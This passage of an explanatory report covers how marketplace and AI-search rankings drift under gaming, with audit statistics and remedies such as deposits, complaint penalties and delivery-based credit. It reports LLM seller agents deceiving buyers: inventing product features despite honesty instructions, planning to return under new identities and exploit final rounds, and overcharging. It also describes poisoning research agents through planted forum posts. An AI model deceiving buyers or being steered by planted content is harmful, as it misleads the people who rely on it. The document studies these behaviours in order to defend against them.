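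The method assumes that the auditor has data on every relevant difference between patients, that similar patients appear at every insurer, and that all insurers face the same payments and costs. It then counts any remaining difference as gaming, which would be a serious problem in a marketplace. A maker of unusually good headphones can honestly make more impressive claims than its rivals, but the method would flag it as a suspect unless the auditor had measured quality separately.

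In simulations with 20 agents whose populations differed strongly, seven inspections guided by the best version of the method found 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% for a standard anomaly detector. When the populations were alike, the method had no advantage. Chang and colleagues also ranked US states by how readily their healthcare providers seemed to diagnose diabetes. The ranking correlated with the share of outpatient therapy providers run for profit (correlation 0.29, p = 0.036), but they compared it with 104 state statistics, about five of which would reach p < 0.05 by chance. The method seems useful for deciding whom to inspect, but it can't prove that anyone cheated.

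### How many listings an audit needs

Fisher's transformation turns a correlation r into a number with a nearly normal sampling error:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n listings.

The transformed values of 0.45 and 0.30 are 0.485 and 0.310, a difference of 0.175. With 400 listings in each wave of the audit, the standard error of the difference is √(2/397), or 0.071. The fall is about 2.5 standard errors, which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 for ruling out chance. Still, an audit of this size would miss a true fall from 0.45 to 0.30 about 30% of the time. About 515 listings per wave would reduce that to 20%, which meets the usual target of 80% power.

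Small correlations are much harder to compare. In CHASE, the correlation between looking like a winner and quality fell from 0.13 to 0.06 for video games. The transformed difference is only 0.071, so 80% power requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.071² + 3,

or about 3,100 listings per wave. At the earlier prices, five opinions on each listing would cost $3,100, and buying all the headphones would cost about $400,000.

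Comparing categories also takes more data, because it requires estimating four correlations. With 400 listings in each sample, the extra fall in electronics from the earlier example is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,640 listings in each of the four samples. All these figures assume independent listings and roughly normal data. Ten listings from one maker provide less information than ten from different makers, so a real audit needs somewhat more listings.

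### When the audit becomes a target

If an audit uses a language model to judge quality, and that model favors the same features as the curator, the audit can show an improvement while the ranking gets worse. Suppose the curator and the judge each score a listing by adding its quality, its polish and independent noise. Quality and each noise term have a variance of 1. When polish has a variance of 0.5, the curator's scores correlate at 0.63 with quality and 0.60 with the judge's scores. If some sellers then polish their listings heavily and raise that variance to 3, the correlation with quality falls to 0.45, while the correlation with the judge's scores rises to 0.80.

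People should rate part of the sample in every wave, because a judge's ratings may match theirs at first but not later. Gao and colleagues followed this principle in CHASE by taking documents for their human check from different rounds.

Platforms can also optimise for the audit. Carrier Management (2025) describes a case based on internal Meta documents that Reuters reviewed. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library to see how well the company was dealing with scams. Meta's staff identified the most popular search terms, ran them repeatedly and deleted the suspicious ads they found. They soon reported finding fewer than 100 in a week and none in the last four days. Meta replied that it removed these ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that this was not misleading. The deletions did protect some people, but the results of those searches no longer indicated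 how common scams were elsewhere on the platforms.

In a summary by University College Dublin, Bagchi and his co-authors warn that companies could change their algorithms when they know researchers are studying them. An auditor can reduce this risk by drawing search terms at random, keeping them secret and comparing the results with what ordinary customers saw.

A regulator that has to publish its rules will find it harder to keep an audit secret. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) ask when a public measure can still guarantee that harm is low. Suppose a regulator's software looks for false safety claims about children's headphones, and gives "safe for young ears" a risk score of 0.85 but "gentle on little listeners" only 0.10. A platform could pass the audit by promoting the second wording, while the headphones damage children's hearing as much as before.

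Their remedy is to group wordings with the same meaning and give every member of a group the group's highest risk score. Switching wordings then gains the platform nothing, and

harmful share of recommendations ≤ audit score/α + η.

Here α is the lowest such score among the harmful groups, and η is the largest share of recommendations that could involve mislabelled items. With an audit score of 0.20, an α of 0.85 and no labelling errors, at most 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful. If the regulator instead scores each wording separately and the lowest score for a harmful wording is 0.10, the limit becomes 200%, which is useless.

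Burnat and Davidson tested this on 500 synthetic catalogues, in which the platform chose the most profitable recommendations that would pass the audit. When the audit scored each version of an item separately, all the recommendations were harmful. With group scores, 11.6% were harmful on average. Every harmful item had been given a low-scoring twin, so the first result shows how a platform can exploit separate scoring, but not how common this is. An average error rate is not enough to set η, because a platform could promote only the mislabelled items. The guarantee also doesn't cover new wordings outside the published groups, which is a big gap because a language model can write another hundred versions of a claim in a minute.

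### When to say that a market has drifted

A reasonable rule is to call a decline drift only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The link between score and quality has fallen by more than chance would explain. The auditor has drawn every sample from the whole pool in the same way and measured quality with information that neither producers nor the curator wrote.
2. The fall persists in at least one later wave.
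3. Today's curator still works well on archived listings, and today's buyers still value the products that scored well before. The fall also appears among producers who were there throughout, and with paid placements left out.
4. Listings have moved towards what the curator rewards, and at least one causal comparison links this movement to the fall. For example, the fall is larger in exposed categories, or it follows a change in the rule after a delay.

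If only the first two conditions hold, the auditor can say that the ranking has become less informative but not why. The Etsy study offers some evidence for only the first half of the fourth condition.

A shop doesn't have to wait for all four before acting. If the top-ranked headphones satisfy people no better than randomly chosen ones, the ranking needs fixing whatever the cause. But the right remedy depends on the cause. Retraining the curator on new buyers' ratings might correct for a change in tastes, but it might also give sellers who buy reviews another score to game.

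## Ways to tie ranking back to what people receive

A new score doesn't help for long if producers can raise it as easily as the old one. It is more promising to select producers based on what they have supplied in the past, or to make false claims unprofitable. A curator can also change how much each measure counts or remove offending content.

### Selecting by past results

In the simulation where websites rewrote their own profiles, selection got worse partly because the agent chose sites before it saw any of their documents. Guo and colleagues designed a remedy, Delivery-Evidence Credit, that shows the agent what each site has supplied before. A site has "delivered" if the final answer cites at least one of its documents. For each request, the platform does the following:

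1. It searches its records for earlier requests with similar needs, and a language model judges which of them are relevant.
2. *Credit*: if an answer to one of those requests cited a site's document, and the document's title also supports the new request, the platform attaches a note to the site's profile. The note gives the old request and the cited titles.
3. The agent reads the profiles and notes and chooses its sites.
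4. *Withhold*: the platform drops a chosen site if the site has changed its original profile, the agent has already chosen it for at least two comparable requests, and no answer to such a request has cited it. At most one freed place goes to another site, which must have a past citation.
5. The platform records which documents the answer cites. Each adaptive site sees its own results before it next revises its profile.

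For the request about golf tourism in Spain, Withhold replaced Academia.edu with The Guardian, because The Guardian had supplied a document for an earlier request about Spanish golf courses.

The table shows the results over 60 days. Exposure is the ten adaptive sites' share of the space in answers.

| | Selection quality (0 to 100) | Exposure of adaptive sites |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 51.91 | 5.11% |
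| Ten sites adapt | 50.66 | 7.60% |
| With Withhold only | 50.87 | 7.14% |
| With Credit only | 52.06 | 6.36% |
| With both | 52.80 | 7.34% |

Guo and colleagues report a welfare gain of 2.01 points, but this isn't purely a gain for users. It also counts the adaptive sites' exposure as a benefit, at the rate at which adaptation had traded quality for exposure. That rate is (51.91 − 50.66)/(7.60 − 5.11), or about 0.50, so

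welfare gain = (52.80 − 50.66) + 0.50 × (7.34 − 7.60) ≈ 2.01.

Selection quality for users was 2.14 points higher with the remedy than without it, and 0.89 points higher than before anyone adapted. The answers themselves barely improved. Their average correctness score from a model judge was 4.571 with the remedy and 4.554 without it.

The remedy's effect on the profiles is more impressive. By the end, the share of claims with no cited document behind them was 43.8% lower than without it. The sites still optimized only for exposure, but they now got more requests on topics where they could deliver, so their own records gave them a reason to advertise those topics. Even when the agent saw only the sites' own text, without the notes, selection quality was 2.47 points higher than with profiles from the market without the remedy.

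The remedy still helped when sites could rewrite their documents as well as their profiles. Two complete repeats of the main simulation gave smaller welfare gains of 1.31 and 1.58. But a citation shows only that a language model used a document, so a site could earn credit with text that models tend to cite. Withhold also never applies to a site that keeps its original profile, so a site could avoid it by exaggerating in that profile from the start and never changing it.

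A shop could count the purchases that buyers keep and tell the agent, for example, that 40 people who wanted headphones to wear with glasses bought and kept this pair. Matching the record to a particular need seems to matter a great deal. When Guo and colleagues reranked sites by their overall citation record, selection quality in a 30-day test fell from 51.01 to 41.95, presumably because a site that is a good source on medicine can be a poor one on golf.

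### Producers without a record

A new headphone maker has no record of purchases that buyers kept. The agent could still choose a newcomer because of its profile, but the newcomer would get no note from Credit and couldn't fill a place freed by Withhold. The simulation doesn't show how newcomers would fare, because all 100 sites started on the same day. The ten largest sites' share was no higher with the remedy than without it, but this is only mildly reassuring because all the sites started on equal terms.

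A shop can reserve some prominent places for newcomers. Suppose it gets 100,000 searches for headphones a month and reserves one place in 1% of them, which makes 1,000 appearances. If ten new listings shared these equally, each would get 100 appearances, and if 5% of those led to a sale, each would make five sales a month. If 500 listings shared them, each would get two appearances, which is too few to learn anything.

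If newcomers get favourable treatment, dishonest sellers have a reason to pose as newcomers. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, researchers asked GPT-4o sellers about their plans. In markets that relied on ratings alone, 63% of the answers showed an intention to come back under a new identity, and every seller planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating would no longer matter. A refundable deposit deals with both problems better than a probation period, because a seller has to pay it again under each new name and can still lose it in the last round.

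### Deposits on claims

The same simulation tested the warrants described earlier, which are deposits that buyers can challenge. A seller stakes $8 to warrant an item as high quality. An honest sale of a high-quality item earns the seller $4. Selling a low-quality item as high quality earns $6, but the seller loses the $8 if the buyer challenges the claim. A challenge costs the buyer $1. If a share p of deceived buyers challenge, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, so honest high-quality sales are more profitable once more than a quarter of deceived buyers do so.

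With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales (13%) were deceptive, compared with 14 of 462 (3%) with warrants. Warrants also nearly doubled buyers' total gain, from 776 to 1,485, and raised sellers' profits by about a third. An earlier experiment that the paper cites also found less cheating when language-model sellers offered warrants to human buyers.

These are averages of only five runs, and the amount of cheating depended heavily on the set-up. In a version where sellers could exchange messages and heard about a price war, deceptive sales averaged 9.8 without warrants and 8.0 with them. The difference is negligible, and both figures are lower than the 14 in the main test with warrants. Sellers also couldn't act on the price war, because the platform set all the prices.

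The deposit itself costs an honest seller little. If a maker sells 1,000 pairs of headphones a month and the marketplace holds $8 per pair for a month, the maker has $8,000 tied up. At 10% annual interest, this costs $67 a month, or about 7 cents a pair. Wrong decisions on challenges could cost much more. In the simulation, a challenge succeeds only if the claim is false, but a real marketplace would have to decide whether headphones are "comfortable". Sellers would probably respond by offering warrants on claims that are easy to prove, such as weight, and staying vague about the rest.

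### Penalties based on complaints

A platform that can't check claims may still be able to use complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for language-model sellers, which invented product features in 63% to 80% of cases even when their instructions told them to be honest. A seller's reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1, and buyers see it as a star rating. After each round, reputation partly recovers and then falls by

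c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, τ (tau) is a tolerance, c sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers. The extra harshness is there because Yang and colleagues assume that people complain less about sellers they trust.

In the main version, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, τ is 7.5% and λ is 3.6. An honest seller with a complaint rate of 5% loses nothing. If c is 1, a seller with a perfect reputation and a complaint rate of 12.5% loses 4.6 × 0.05 = 0.23, or more than one star out of five. At half that reputation, it would lose 0.14.

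Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a penalty proportional to all complaints and 96% under three standard reputation systems. The protection is weaker for small sellers. An honest seller with 20 sales has a 26% chance of getting at least two mistaken complaints, which puts it over the tolerance, while one with 1,000 sales would almost never exceed it. Rivals could also file false complaints, which the simulation left out.

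The penalty alone hardly changed what sellers wrote. Invented features became much less common only when the seller's agent was also told, after its reputation fell, to reconsider its recent behaviour. When the agent kept that note in memory, fabrication fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. But a real seller doesn't have to give its agent this note. In the comparisons of buyer welfare, every seller's agent received it, so the results don't show how well the penalty alone would protect buyers.

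A calculating seller can also lie just enough to stay within the tolerance. Let h be the share of buyers it misleads and d the share of those who complain. It escapes the penalty as long as

d × h + 0.05 × (1 − h) ≤ 0.075.

If half of misled buyers complain, the seller can mislead 5.6% of its customers. If only 10% complain, it can mislead half its customers, and if 7.5% complain, it can mislead all of them. Complaints are probably this rare for children's headphones that don't protect hearing. When Yang and colleagues told language models to exploit the tolerance, the models exceeded it and lost their reputations, but a seller that calculated the limit might stay within it.

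### Showing buyers what they paid for

In the repair market simulated by Erlei and Meub, a seller could do a $2 job and charge for a $6 one. An obvious remedy is *verifiability*, which means buyers can see which job the seller did, and the seller must charge for that job. The table compares the share of the possible gains from trade achieved in the AI markets with the share achieved in an earlier experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

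| | Without verifiability | With verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| People, anonymous sellers | 13% | 34% |
| People, recognisable sellers | 14% | 46% |
| AI with no stated goal, anonymous sellers | 47% | 9% |
| AI with no stated goal, recognisable sellers | 78% | 50% |
| AI with self-interested sellers, anonymous | 50% | 20% |
| AI with self-interested sellers, recognisable | 19% | 35% |

Verifiability helped people in both cases, but it helped the AI markets in only one of four. In theory, it works because buyers can compare profit margins. A seller who charges $3 for the small job and $7 for the big one makes $1 on either, so has no reason to do the wrong one. The AI buyers looked for low prices instead. Self-interested sellers ended up charging about $3 for the small job and less than the $6 cost of the big one. They then planned to do the small job for nearly everybody, whatever the problem.

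Making sellers liable for solving the problem worked better in single-round markets, but sellers with no stated goal still charged about $8 for either job. That left buyers with $2, only slightly more than the $1.60 they would have had by not buying. A buyer's agent that calculated margins might make verifiability work too, although Erlei and Meub didn't test this.

### Changing what the score counts

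A shop could rank headphones by what buyers say about them three months later. Sellers find it harder to influence these answers than clicks, especially if the shop picks the buyers at random and doesn't tell sellers who they are. This method mostly disadvantages small and new producers. If 80% of buyers are satisfied, a shop needs about 250 answers to estimate that figure to within 5 points. If one buyer in ten replies, getting that many answers takes 2,500 sales, which a small maker may never reach.

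Another option is to keep a measure that sellers can game but give it less weight. Suppose a shop has two measures of quality. Sellers' descriptions are perfectly accurate until somebody games them. The record of kept purchases can't be gamed, but its random errors vary as much as quality does. The shop gives the descriptions a weight of w and the record a weight of 1 − w. In the model of muddled information, sellers inflate a measure in proportion to its reward, so with the highest stakes used there (r = 3),

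score = quality + 3w² × gaming ability + (1 − w) × error.

| Weight on descriptions | Correlation of score with quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 1/2 | 0.74 |
| 1/3 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.71 |

A shop that relied on data from before the gaming began would put all the weight on the descriptions, which is the worst choice in the table; the best weight is one third. Frankel and Kartik reach the same general conclusion, that an evaluator should use manipulable data less than its apparent accuracy would justify. With the lower weight, an honest seller gets less credit than before for an informative description.

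Cruder methods can hurt the wrong producers. Guo and colleagues tested a filter that deletes phrases typical of generative engine optimisation. It removed text from seven of the 90 profiles that never changed and from none of the ten that adapted. Selection quality fell slightly, and the sites that adapted gained exposure.

Adding noise to the ranking makes every edit less profitable. Suppose two pairs of headphones have the same score and an edit adds one point to one of them. Without noise, the edited pair always comes first. If the curator adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 to each score, it comes first only 64% of the time. The same is true of a pair that is really one point better, so noise improves the ranking only if it discourages enough gaming to make up for the errors it adds.

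Keeping the selection rule secret has a similar drawback, because it also prevents honest producers from learning what would help them. Producers can still experiment, too. The websites in Guo and colleagues' simulation never saw the rule, but they gained exposure by learning from their own results. In a real market, secrecy probably favours large sellers, which can test many titles at once.

### Google's rules for AI answers

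In May 2026, Google added wording to its spam policy to cover attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google called the change a clarification, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that it applies existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. A BBC investigation had found that misleading web pages could influence Google's AI Overviews and other chatbots, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*.

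Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policy bans publishing large numbers of pages that add little for users, whether or not AI wrote them. Honest producers who haven't read the rules could break some of them. For example, a headphone maker that sends a reviewer a free pair in exchange for an article with a link is engaging in link spam, unless the link is tagged as one Google shouldn't count.

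Some sites publish other companies' pages mainly so that those pages benefit from the site's good rank. Google may penalise such pages, but in results shown to users in the European Economic Area, it may only rank them on their own merits, separately from the rest of the site, and eligible sites can take a dispute to mediation. This seems fairer to a useful page on the wrong site, because the page loses only the advantage it gained from the site's rank.

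Google's status dashboard lists four spam updates in 2026, one in 2025 and three in 2024. The 2026 updates began on 24 March, 24 June, 18 August and 24 September. The dashboard gives the length of each rollout, from 19.5 hours to almost 27 days, but not how much spam the update removed.

Enforcement is difficult because promotional text on a forum can look just like a customer's advice. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three kinds of defence against planted recommendations, and none worked without making the AI's reports worse. Excluding forums also excludes honest advice, such as a commuter's post about wearing headphones with glasses. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Google hasn't explained how it will enforce the rule or what separates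 an earned mention from an engineered one.

Liu and colleagues recommend checking where a cited page came from, how it got published and how soon afterwards an AI tool cited it. A curator could be more cautious about very new pages from open publishing sites. This would delay paid posts and honest warnings equally, including a warning about a faulty battery.

### Laws on paid ranking and reviews

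Some rules apply to the curator itself, which may profit from a bad ranking. EU Directive 2019/2161 makes it an unfair commercial practice to show consumers search results without clearly disclosing payments for higher rank. Online marketplaces must also tell consumers the main factors that determine the order. These duties let people give paid results less weight, but they don't prevent a platform from ranking by payment, which harmed buyers most in Affonso's simulation. The directive refers to a consumer's own search, so it's not obvious how it applies when a shopping agent searches for them.

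Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited businesses from buying fake reviews or paying for reviews on condition that they are positive. The refunds for five-star Amazon reviews described earlier would fall under this rule, although a regulator would still have to find the sellers.

### Do curators catch up?

Schwartz (2026) reports in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* that Mueller, who works at Google, thinks search systems will eventually recognise simple tricks for appearing in AI answers, as they did with keyword stuffing. Ray's figures seem to support this, since they suggest that Google now recommends fewer of the companies that rank themselves first. The opposite view is that every fix starts a new round of gaming. Link farms appeared after Google began using links, and affiliate pages slowly recovered between its updates.

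Both views can be right, because a trick can make money before the curator catches it, as bought reviews do. Google's spam updates in 2026 began 92, 55 and 37 days apart, although its automated systems also work between updates. If the $14 posts that Liu and colleagues bought earned a seller $2 a day and Google took 37 days to catch them, the seller would profit $60. An established headphone maker, which could lose its place in Google's results, has more to lose from being caught than an anonymous site that can start again under another name.

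A fix doesn't have to start an endless race, though. With Delivery-Evidence Credit, the adaptive websites took only 2% of their opportunities to change their terms in the last 20 days, and settled on more accurate profiles than before. These websites had fewer tricks than real producers do, and sellers in a real shop would probably try to fake the kept purchases. But faking a purchase costs more than changing a title. If the marketplace takes a 15% commission, each fake sale of a $129 pair costs the seller about $19, plus postage.
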